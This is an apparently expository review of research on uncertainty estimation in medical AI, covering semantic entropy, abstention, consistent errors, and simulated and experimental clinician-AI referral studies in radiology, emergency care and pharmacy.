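*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared several of these measures on 1,810 exam-style questions from 11 specialties. It covered ten open models and, for semantic entropy only, three from OpenAI. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers per question, did best overall. AUROC here is the chance that a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a random right one. In a run with more randomness than usual, semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral 7B to 0.90 for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A small Llama model answered only 42% of the questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.87, so its uncertainty was a good guide to which answers to discard.

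The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

| Specialty | Correct answers | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 94% | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 89% | 0.90 |
| Pediatrics | 90% | 0.84 |
| Neurology | 88% | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93% | 0.71 |
| Speech and language pathology | 31% | 0.50 |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The AUROC for psychology depends on about six wrong answers, because there were only 106 questions. In speech and language pathology, where GPT-4.1 did worst, semantic entropy identified wrong answers no better than chance. All ten open models scored between 27% and 35% on the same questions, so errors in the answer key might be partly responsible.

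Asking every question ten times takes a lot of time and computation, so Testoni and Calixto tried a measure that needs less of both on two models that write out their reasoning before answering. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of the word "wait" in the reasoning. A simple regression on these three counts, fitted to 40% of the questions, did nearly as well as semantic entropy on the rest. Wrong answers were more common when the reasoning was longer.

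They also built conformal sets from 20 answers per question for three open models, aiming to include the right option 90% of the time in six common specialties. DeepSeek-R1's sets included it 93.8% of the time and averaged 1.18 options. Llama 3.1 70B's sets included it only 85.5% of the time and averaged 1.08 options. The smaller Llama sets looked more decisive, but a doctor relying on the 90% target would have been misled.

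Uncertainty scores are much less informative for questions about medical images. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight measures on 12 models, all open except GPT-4.1 mini, using 1,680 questions about scans, microscope slides and other images. Even the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered only 47% correctly. The best AUROC was 0.72, and semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.66.

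The probability of the chosen answer's letter was among the best measures of uncertainty for 11 of the 12 models. This seems to conflict with Testoni and Calixto's result, but they averaged token probability over whole answers, so their measure included doubt about wording. When a provider reveals token probabilities and the answer is a single letter, the letter's probability may be a better measure of uncertainty than ten repeated answers.

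Fazla and colleagues also found that uncertainty scores were least useful where the model was least accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69% of questions about MRI scans correctly, and its uncertainty scores worked best there. On endoscopy and tissue slides it answered about a third correctly, and no uncertainty measure had an AUROC much above 0.60. The small Llama model does not fit this pattern, and neither do some of the models Fazla and colleagues tested. Still, a hospital cannot assume that a score tested on MRI scans will work on tissue slides.

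Researchers have also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which requires access to the network's internals. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) used it in *MedBayes-Lite* with small, older medical language models, then calibrated the results and withheld low-confidence answers. When they trained the models on one set of exam questions and tested them on another, an uncalibrated model made confident errors on about 21% of the questions about serious conditions, and their method reduced this to almost zero.

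However, the method did not get better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong, so the improvement must have come largely from lowering confidence for right and wrong answers alike, which meant withholding some correct ones. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's raw scores by a single number, calibrated the models just as well with less computation. Ensembles ranked the answers better.

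Stated confidence differs greatly between newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test without a medical focus, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident but had the best Brier score, 0.103. The Brier score measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and results, so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. A confidence threshold that works for one model could be useless for another.

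### Missing information and missing answers

A safe model should also decline to answer when it lacks the information it needs. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Confidence Fails*, using 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows results for four of the five models they tested, all now superseded. The last column gives the share of all questions on which the model chose a wrong option with a stated confidence above 80%.

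| Model | Correct, original questions | Stated confidence, original questions | Abstained, right option removed | Stated confidence, right option removed | Confidently wrong, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | 100% | 76% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its stated confidence fell more when the right option was missing, by 12 points compared with 5. About 23% of GPT-5's wrong answers had stated confidence above 80%, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. Software that withheld answers with confidence below 80% would have stopped most of GPT-5's errors, but it would also have withheld some correct answers to the original questions.

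Token probabilities would have helped with some models. When the right option was missing, the stated confidence of Llama 3 8B, the fifth model, averaged 97%, but the average probability of its chosen letter was 28%, barely above the 25% expected if all four options were equally likely. For GPT-4o, the chosen letter's probability was 88%, so it was no more useful as a warning than the stated confidence. OpenAI did not make token probabilities available for GPT-5.

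The replacement option may have confused the models, because "insufficient information" was not strictly true. The questions still contained all the clinical details, and only the right answer was missing from the options. Fazla and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the right answer with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy still fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model, but average uncertainty rarely rose. Uncertainty on the original question gave some warning of which correct answers would become errors, with an AUROC of 0.65 for the best measure on Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

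Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings that some clinical details might be missing, but GPT-5's accuracy and confidence barely changed. The researchers treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. However, the questions still contained all their original details, and confidence arguably should have stayed about the same, since accuracy did.

Machcha and colleagues came closer to a real consultation by removing details that a doctor would need. They used GPT-4.1 mini to identify and delete these facts from questions in two medical collections, then measured uncertainty by the size of conformal sets. Removing the facts changed set size much less than adding an option to abstain did. Part of that difference may be arithmetic, because an extra option allows a larger set.

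Human reviewers judged that abstaining was appropriate for 78% of the altered questions they checked, but the models abstained on only 13% of the questions where it was appropriate. When a model did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time. Machcha and colleagues conclude that models rarely abstain without need, but abstaining at random would have been right more often, 78% of the time. The percentages also fit a sample as small as 49 questions with seven abstentions, so the 71% is very uncertain. The low rate of abstention is better supported. The Qwen models abstained slightly less often with a "thinking" mode turned on.

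### Keeping several diagnoses open

Doctors often express uncertainty as a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, which they narrow as test results arrive. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, April 2026) tested how well 21 language models do this. They included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, which were recent at the time, though newer models have since overtaken them.

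The researchers used 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each model worked through every case three times, answering questions in order about the differential, the tests to request, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Most questions had several correct options. Medical students compared the answers with the manual's key.

Models failed to give a fully correct differential diagnosis in most cases, with failure rates often above 80%. Yet every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities in mind.

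The scoring exaggerates the gap between differential and final diagnosis. An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question lists eight diseases and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get at least one wrong, and so fail the question, 83% of the time. A final diagnosis usually involves fewer choices. On the study's other measure of accuracy, which appears to give partial credit, the differential was still well below the final diagnosis, by about 21 percentage points.

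A model also failed if it listed too many diseases, so the failure rate alone does not show that models narrow the list too soon. The study did not measure confidence, and no doctors took the test for comparison. The models ran with optional reasoning settings turned off, which may have lowered some scores. The cases are public, so some models may have seen them in training, which could have raised their scores.

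Models designed for reasoning averaged 0.76 on a combined score for all the stages, compared with 0.67 for the others. They were still weakest at the differential. This matters because doctors use the differential to decide which tests to order, so a disease missing from it may never be tested for.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

Repeated sampling can help show when a model is guessing, because guesses tend to vary. If a model has not learned a fact, it may give several answers similar probabilities, and the random choice of tokens will then produce different ones. In cardiology, GPT-4.1's wrong answers were usually less consistent than its right ones, which supports this reasoning.

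Semantic entropy can miss errors that a model has learned from its training text. If much of that text repeats an outdated treatment, the model may recommend that treatment every time. *Semantic Energy* describes a question to which a model gave five wrong answers with the same meaning. The semantic entropy was zero, the same as for a fact the model had learned correctly.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions. In 77% of the results for GPT-4.1, at least 80% of its 50 answers to a question agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The model was wrong on 52% of the questions overall, so about 70% of its errors came with high agreement, and a flag for low agreement would have missed them.

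A smaller check on newer models, with ten answers per question, gave mixed results. When at least eight of the ten answers to a question agreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time. In both the GPT and Claude families, the most consistent model was not the most accurate.

These error rates are probably much higher than for ordinary medical questions, because the GPQA questions were chosen to be difficult and a few may have wrong answer keys. GPT-4.1 answered about 90% of Testoni and Calixto's questions correctly in most specialties. More important for medicine, errors can be as consistent as correct answers.

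Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same for only 35% of the questions. A model that tends to avoid the letter D can give the same answer 50 times for reasons unrelated to the science. Shuffling the options between repeats, as Testoni and Calixto did, reveals this problem but cannot detect incorrect information the model has learned about a drug.

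Asking different models can expose an error that one model repeats consistently, unless they have all learned the same falsehood. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports that disagreement between models identified such errors. But Ding found that models from different companies often make the same errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of 46 questions wrong, and on 10 of the 14 they chose the same wrong option. About 38% would have matched by chance, given how often each model picked each letter.

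Different companies' models learn from much of the same text, so they can agree on a wrong answer, just as the members of an ensemble trained on mislabelled fractures can. Disagreement between models does not always indicate missing knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces some patterns in models' errors to shared prompts and preferences for certain answer letters.

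A doctor who gets three different answers to the same question therefore has a good reason to check them. Ten identical answers are weaker evidence that the model is right, and a second model's agreement adds less evidence than an independent opinion would. None of the medical benchmarks above tested disagreement between models, so it is unclear how many repeated clinical errors a second model would catch.

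## Simulations of sending uncertain cases to clinicians

Most of the tests described so far measured only how the software performed by itself, not how patients would fare if clinicians took over the cases about which a model is uncertain. Testing every such arrangement in a clinical trial would be slow and expensive, so researchers usually estimate the result from stored records. They collect cases with a model's output, a clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. They count the clinician's decision where the model was uncertain and the model's output everywhere else, then compare the combined score with what the clinicians and the model achieved separately. The clinicians in these records never worked with the model.

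### What a flag can gain

Suppose a model gives answers for 1,000 patients and 100 are wrong. An uncertainty flag catches 70% of the errors and leaves 80% of the correct answers unflagged. It therefore flags 70 wrong answers and 180 right ones, or 250 in all. Only 28% of the flagged answers are wrong, and 30 errors remain among the 750 patients without a flag.

Whether patients benefit depends on what clinicians do with the 250 flagged cases. The model was right for 180 of them, which is 72%, so clinicians have to be right more often than that for the team to beat the model. If they are right for 90% of the flagged cases, the team's accuracy is 94.5%, compared with 90% for the model alone. If they are right for only 60%, it falls to 87%. In general,

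team accuracy = model accuracy + share referred × (clinicians' accuracy − model's accuracy),

where the two accuracies in brackets are for the referred cases only. Those cases are often hard for people too, so clinicians' overall accuracy is usually too optimistic a figure to use here.

The team also has to outperform clinicians who work without the model. In this example the model is wrong for 30 of the 750 unflagged patients (4%), so handing those patients to the model reduces errors only if clinicians would have made more than 30 errors among them. Otherwise the benefit is that clinicians have 750 fewer cases to assess.

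### Simulations without clinicians' decisions

The simplest simulations measure a model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, without including clinicians' decisions on the rest. In *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, a model classified 92.4% of skin lesions correctly. When the researchers set aside the most uncertain 10% for a dermatologist, accuracy on the remaining lesions was 95.1%, and when they set aside 20%, it was 98.2%.

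These figures imply that the model was right for about 69% of the lesions in the most uncertain fifth. Sending those lesions to a dermatologist would improve accuracy only if the dermatologist did better than that, and the simulation did not include any dermatologist's answers. It shows that the uncertainty measure found many of the errors, but not that a dermatologist would have corrected them.

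This method can still compare ways of choosing which cases to refer. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared five uncertainty measures with two "learned deferral" models on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. Learned deferral models treat "ask a human" as one more possible answer and learn during training when to give it. The score was balanced accuracy on the images each method did not refer, meaning the average of the model's accuracy on eyes with glaucoma and its accuracy on healthy eyes.

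One of the learned deferral models mostly referred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Both learned deferral models were also very sensitive to small changes in a setting that controls how many cases they refer. With three of the uncertainty measures, including the ordinary confidence score, accuracy on the remaining images rose as the researchers referred more. SWAG, which samples several versions of one network from around the average of its weights late in training, performed best overall. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy on the remaining images fell steadily because the method referred images that were more likely to be classified correctly than the ones it kept.

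SWAG also did best, and dropout worst, on images that the researchers had blurred or covered with noise. They then tried real photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, which was the closest the study came to the situation epistemic uncertainty is meant for. They dropped this test because none of the models could classify the photographs acceptably.

### Adding recorded decisions

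*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) used real decisions by nine physicians, who had each looked for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, on up to 414 chest X-rays. The researchers judged each physician and the model against the combined opinion of the other physicians. They counted the model as uncertain when its confidence score was between about 0.36 and 0.64, as it was for 20.8% of the X-rays.

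| | All X-rays | X-rays on which the model was uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 80.8% | 69.8% |
| Model | 84.7% | 59.6% |
| Simulated team | 86.9% | 69.8% |

The formula above gives almost the same result for the team, 86.8% (84.7% plus 20.8% of the 10.2-point gap). The team's gain over the model is small because the model was uncertain about only a fifth of the X-rays. The confidence intervals for the team and the model overlap.

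Reversing the order worked less well. When physicians read every X-ray and the model's answer replaced theirs only if they were unsure, accuracy was 82.4%. Physicians reported being unsure about only 5.6% of the X-rays, and some were often confident when wrong. Doctors who consulted the model only when unsure would therefore have missed most of its benefit.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

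Breast screening is the most common subject of these simulations, because screening programmes keep large archives that record radiologists' decisions and later diagnoses. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated a radiologist working with a model from the German company Vara, which funded the study. The model alone was worse than the average radiologist at finding cancers and at recognising normal mammograms, but the simulated team was better than the radiologist at both. On data from two clinics that had not contributed to training, the team found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the normal mammograms. The model cleared 63% of the examinations as normal without a radiologist.

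A weaker reader can improve a team if it decides only the cases it reads well. The model had an AUROC of 0.98 on the mammograms to which it gave its most extreme scores. But the archive contained only cancers that at least one of two radiologists had originally found, so the simulation could not show how the team would have done on cancers that both had missed.

A Dutch simulation used an explicit uncertainty estimate to decide who reads each mammogram. Sarah Verboom and others at Radboud University Medical Center published it in *Radiology* in August 2025, and the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, summarised it in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The simulation used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women from the Dutch national screening programme, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The model gave each examination a score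 for the probability of cancer and an estimate of how uncertain that score was. If the uncertainty was above a threshold, the radiologists' recorded decision counted. Otherwise the model alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The team tried eight measures of uncertainty, some based on Monte Carlo dropout and some on the model's ordinary output. They used half of the data to find thresholds that sent as few examinations as possible to radiologists without reducing the number of cancers found or increasing the number of women recalled, then tested them on the other half. The table shows the results for the best measure. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, HealthManagement's account of the study, gives the figures for the model alone.

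| Per 1,000 examinations | Two radiologists | Simulated team | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by radiologists | 1,000 | 619 | 0 |
| Women recalled | 23.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 |
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 6.6 | similar to two radiologists |

The uncertainty estimate separated the model's stronger predictions from its weaker ones. The model's AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. The model confidently dismissed only one cancer that the radiologists had found, and the hybrid therefore missed it. It was an early, non-invasive cancer in a 52-year-old woman, and one of her two radiologists had also considered the mammogram normal.

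However, the best-performing measure was the entropy of the model's average score for the most suspicious area of the breast. This entropy measures total rather than epistemic uncertainty, and it is highest for scores in the middle of the range. If a mammogram unlike any in the training data received a score near zero, it would count as certain and no radiologist would see it.

The simulation had little chance of revealing this weakness, because all the mammograms came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. The comparison with a strategy that ignores uncertainty is also less impressive than it looks, because that strategy sent only the examinations with the highest scores to radiologists. They had to read 91.1% of examinations for it to match double reading. A rule that sent examinations with middling scores would have performed more like the uncertainty-based strategy,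 since entropy selects much the same cases.

Measures that do target epistemic uncertainty have not clearly done better on mammograms. An earlier study by the same group, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024), compared the entropy of the average output with the variance between runs in which random layers of the network were turned off. The network found 97.1% of cancers in the half of suspicious areas with the lowest entropy and 96.9% in the half with the lowest variance.

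This kind of simulation leaves some practical questions open. Radiologists would read 38% fewer examinations, but the remaining ones may take longer, and nobody measured reading time. The model alone would have made 19% of the decisions to recall a woman. In an interview with the medical outlet AJMC (2025), Verboom expected different numbers in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

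Results from live screening suggest that recall rates may not stay as constant as they did in the Dutch simulation. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a prospective study in which radiologists did not read about two thirds of the mammograms. The programme found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women. The system selected mammograms by risk score, not by uncertainty, so its results do not contradict the Dutch ones.

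### Hiding doubtful predictions in emergency departments

In the mammography simulations, either the model or the radiologists decided each case. In most hospitals a clinician makes every decision and the model only advises, so simulating its use also requires an assumption about when clinicians would follow the advice. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) reports such a simulation for emergency departments at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and at a Boston hospital.

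One model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care within a day, and another predicted at discharge which patients would return within 30 days. Brown and colleagues then trained "auditors", secondary models that select which predictions to hide. Two kinds of auditor selected predictions that were likely to be wrong, and the third selected those with high uncertainty.

The simulated clinicians started from the decision in the patient's record and followed two rules. The first rule was to always accept the model's prediction for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and to accept it 20% of the time for everyone else. The second was to change their minds only when the model predicted a worse outcome than they had. The researchers based these rules on earlier studies of how doctors respond to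 alerts and on advice from an emergency physician.

The table gives AUROCs for predicting what happened to the patients.

| | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Clinicians see every prediction | Likely errors hidden (simple auditor) | Likely errors hidden (decision trees) | Uncertain predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 | 0.775 | 0.773 |
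| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 | 0.806 | 0.807 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885 | 0.917 | 0.916 |

At triage, the model did better than the clinicians, and hiding some of its predictions lost most of the benefit. At discharge, the clinicians did better than the model, and showing them all of its predictions did harm. Hiding the uncertain predictions prevented most of that harm, but clinicians with the model then did better than clinicians without it only at Vanderbilt, and in Boston they did worse.

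The auditors were crude. The researchers labelled roughly half of the training predictions "high uncertainty" for the uncertainty auditor, so it was bound to hide many good ones. They also tested an artificial model that looked up the right answer 95% of the time. With that model, the team's AUROC for triage at Vanderbilt was 0.941 when clinicians saw every prediction and at most 0.842 when an auditor intervened. A hospital would need to know whether its model outperforms its clinicians before it could tell whether such an auditor would help.

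Brown and colleagues also measured fairness. For each pair of groups they calculated

½ × |difference in true positive rates| + ½ × |difference in false positive rates|,

so 0 means that the errors fall equally on both. If a team catches 80% of bad outcomes in one group and 70% in the other, with false alarm rates of 20% and 16%, the result is 0.07. They added up the results for race, age and sex.

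Hiding predictions left decisions at least as fair as the clinicians' own when the model was better than the clinicians. When the clinicians were better, their unaided decisions were about as fair as the team's or fairer. With the realistic models, hiding doubtful predictions was often fairer than showing everything, and the uncertainty auditor was more often the fairest of the three. These comparisons used broad groups, such as white and non-white patients or people under and over 50, so they could miss harm to a small group.

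The rules for the simulated clinicians matter as much as the auditors. Varying the 20% acceptance rate changed the results little, but the researchers did not test what would happen without either rule. Because the simulated clinicians ignored every prediction of a better outcome, the model could never falsely reassure them. A real doctor might send a sick patient home because the software predicted a low risk, and preventing that error is one of the main reasons to hide an unreliable prediction.

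The records are also an imperfect standard. If a nurse correctly rates a patient as urgent and fast treatment keeps that patient out of intensive care, the nurse's decision counts as a false alarm in the data.

### An AI agent in the clinician's place

In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) gave the decisions to a language model instead of writing rules for a simulated clinician. No clinician took part. A separate network was trained on 137,593 chest X-rays to detect eight findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The researchers ran this network 30 times per image with Monte Carlo dropout and used the standard deviation of the results to measure epistemic uncertainty.

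They first tested how well this measure helps identify the network's errors. Ranking predictions by confidence alone, meaning their distance from 50%, gave an AUROC of 0.74. Adding the dropout uncertainty raised it to 0.77. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.033). The flag in the invented example of 1,000 patients has a similar AUROC of 0.75, the average of its 70% and 80% success rates. Like that flag, a detector of this quality would still miss many errors and raise many false alarms.

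Dropout did better here than in Wundram and Baumgartner's glaucoma test. This may be partly because Hauke and colleagues kept it active throughout the network, while Wundram and Baumgartner used it in a single layer.

The language model, OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5.1, then acted as a clinical assistant for 500 patients. For each finding, it could accept the network's prediction or escalate, for example by requesting a radiologist's opinion or a CT scan. It received either the network's raw numbers or a yes/no flag for elevated risk of error. Each format came with or without the dropout uncertainty, making four conditions.

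The agent escalated 63% of the network's errors when it received the uncertainty as raw numbers and 79% when it received the same information as a flag. Among "unreliable" findings, those with above-median dropout uncertainty, the rate of confident misdiagnoses, in which the agent accepted a wrong prediction, fell from 8.5% with raw numbers to 2.7% with the flag.

Both of those conditions included the dropout uncertainty, so the fall from 8.5% to 2.7% shows the effect of the format, not how much epistemic uncertainty adds. A flag based on confidence alone also led to an 11 percentage point increase in the share of errors escalated, compared with showing its raw numbers. The increase was 16 points for the flag that included uncertainty.

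Much of the fall in confident misdiagnoses also came from the agent accepting fewer predictions. It accepted 34% of the unreliable findings when it had raw numbers and 16% when it had the flag, escalating the rest. The share of accepted predictions that were wrong also fell, from about 25% to about 17%. If that share had stayed at 25%, confident misdiagnoses would still have fallen to 4%. The simulation ended at the decision to escalate, so it did not measure how often the second opinion would have been right.

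Hauke and colleagues conclude that the specialised network should do the numerical work and give the agent a simple verdict. That is sensible advice for connecting two pieces of software, but the agent did well largely because it obeyed the flag. A busy doctor who knows that most flags are false alarms might not obey it.

### The assumption behind simulated teams

The simulations that use recorded decisions all assume that people who learn that the model has abstained will decide as they would have without it. Leibig and colleagues say that their design let them avoid modelling how radiologists and software interact. The assumption lets a decision from 2010 stand in for one that a radiologist would make tomorrow, but Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested it on clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* and found that it failed.

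There are several reasons to doubt it. A clinician might take an abstention as a hint about the diagnosis, or as a sign that the case deserves more care. A clinician who sees only referred cases no longer gets easy ones in between. Brown and colleagues add that clinicians may start to ignore predictions that appear only some of the time, or may trust them too much because they believe the bad ones have been removed.

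*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment outside medicine in which 198 people were asked whether there was an animal in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. A model had referred all the photographs to humans. Even in this very simple task, people were right 61.9% of the time when they read that the model had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they knew nothing about it. The researchers suspect that the message made people concentrate harder. The usual simulation would have underestimated the team here, because it assumes that people are equally accurate with or without the message.

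Telling people what the uncertain model had predicted lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. The effect was strongest when the prediction was wrong and they were not told that the model had deferred. They were then right only 41.9% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. What people are told when the model defers therefore affects their accuracy, and a simulation based on old records cannot include this effect.

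People were also less accurate on the photographs that the model misclassified. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 50.5% of these, compared with 66.3% of those it classified correctly. If clinicians are less accurate on the cases a model gets wrong, referral will correct fewer errors than their overall accuracy suggests. Simulations that use recorded human decisions capture this problem, which is their main advantage over simulations that discard the referred cases.

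Some simulations also assume that people will accept the model's confident answers. Leibig and colleagues, for example, counted every warning of a possible cancer as accepted. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) show in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* how far real readers can depart from this assumption. They replaced the second of two human readers with a Google model in the records of about 45,600 British women, then had 22 readers settle the cases that needed arbitration. Arbitration happens when readers disagree and, at some clinics, for every proposed recall.

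The readers overruled the model's recall for 93 women who had cancer or would be diagnosed with it within about three years. The first reader and the model together had recalled 32.4% of the women whose cancer appeared between screening rounds, but only 8.8% were still recalled after arbitration. The readers had reason to be sceptical, because arbitration also removed many false alarms and raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%. But a simulation that assumed readers accept the model's warnings would have counted cancers as detected when the readers had dismissed them.

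Researchers can at least calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to change their conclusion. In the study by Farzaneh and colleagues, physicians and the model together would lose their advantage over the model alone if physicians' accuracy on the referred X-rays fell from 69.8% to 59.6%. This 10.2-point drop is about three times the size of the change Bondi and colleagues observed, though their change was an increase and came from people looking for animals.

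## Experiments that show clinicians the model's uncertainty

An experiment can measure how clinicians respond to a warning, which researchers have to assume in a simulation. Researchers give clinicians advice with and without a display of the model's uncertainty and compare their decisions. The results are most useful when researchers report them separately for right and wrong advice, because a display that leads clinicians to reject more wrong advice may also lead them to reject more right advice. Whether the uncertainty comes from a real model also matters, because real models sometimes give wrong advice with low uncertainty.

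Few experiments meet both conditions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied on self-ratings, and only six measured how well trust matched the quality of the advice. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found just two studies on the effect of showing a system's certainty. In one, the display improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the stated certainty was high. A later version, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, counts 13 studies of AI advice in general that distinguished correct from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often led to worse diagnoses, though experts were less likely to follow it.

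### Pharmacists checking filled prescriptions

The most detailed results come from a pharmacy task. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 American pharmacists to compare photographs of filled bottles with reference images and accept or reject each one. Each pharmacist made 100 checks with AI advice and 100 without, and 24 bottles in each set of 100 contained the wrong drug. Half of the pharmacists saw the advice as four checkboxes for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line, and four green boxes meant "accept". The other half also saw a histogram of the model's uncertainty.

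The uncertainty came from a real network, which identified the pills in each photograph 50 times with Monte Carlo dropout. The histogram showed the 50 probabilities for the drug the network had chosen. A single green bar meant every run gave that drug a probability close to 1, and a spread of colours meant the probabilities varied between runs. The network is normally right 98.5% of the time, but the researchers picked photographs for which its advice was right in only 82 of 100 checks, so that pharmacists would see enough errors.

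The table shows how often pharmacists made the correct decision. The figures without AI are averages for all correctly filled bottles and for all misfilled ones.

| Bottle and advice | Checks | No AI | Checkboxes | Checkboxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drug, AI approves it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct drug, AI rejects it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
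| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All checks | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against advice to approve the wrong drug. But each group had only 15 pharmacists, and each pharmacist received such advice only twice, so the percentages represent 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the histogram and 23 out of 30 without it.

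There is better evidence that the histogram helped when the AI rightly rejected a bottle, which happened 330 times in each group. Of all 24 misfilled bottles, pharmacists with the histogram let through an average of 1.2, compared with 2.3 for those with only checkboxes and 4.5 for those without AI. But pharmacists with the histogram also raised more false alarms, rejecting 5.8 of the 76 correctly filled bottles, compared with 3.5 for those with only checkboxes.

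Misfilled bottles are much rarer in a real pharmacy, so the histogram would cause more unnecessary rejections for each error caught. If 15 of 1,000 bottles contained the wrong drug, the advice were always right, and pharmacists behaved as they did in the experiment, the histogram would lead them to catch about 0.6 more misfilled bottles and reject about 50 more correct ones. Lester and colleagues consider unnecessary double-checks acceptable for the sake of safety, which is reasonable for a dangerous drug. Pharmacists might also start to ignore a display that so rarely led them to an error.

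The two groups were imperfectly matched. Pharmacists who saw the histogram were about seven years younger on average, and five of them worked in hospitals, compared with one in the other group. The histogram group also decided faster, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds per check depending on the situation, and age might explain some of that difference.

### When the display is most reassuring about the worst errors

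*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), a companion analysis of the same experiment, examined what the histograms showed in each situation. When the AI rightly approved a bottle, the histogram was always a solid green bar. It also showed high certainty when the AI wrongly approved one, so the display was reassuring about the most dangerous errors. When the AI rightly rejected a misfilled bottle, 16 of the 22 histograms showed a wide spread, which cast doubt on advice that would have prevented harm.

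One likely reason is that the histogram showed the network's uncertainty about which drug was in the bottle, while the pharmacist needed to know whether that drug matched the prescription. The network's uncertainty between two drugs can be high even when neither is the one the doctor prescribed.

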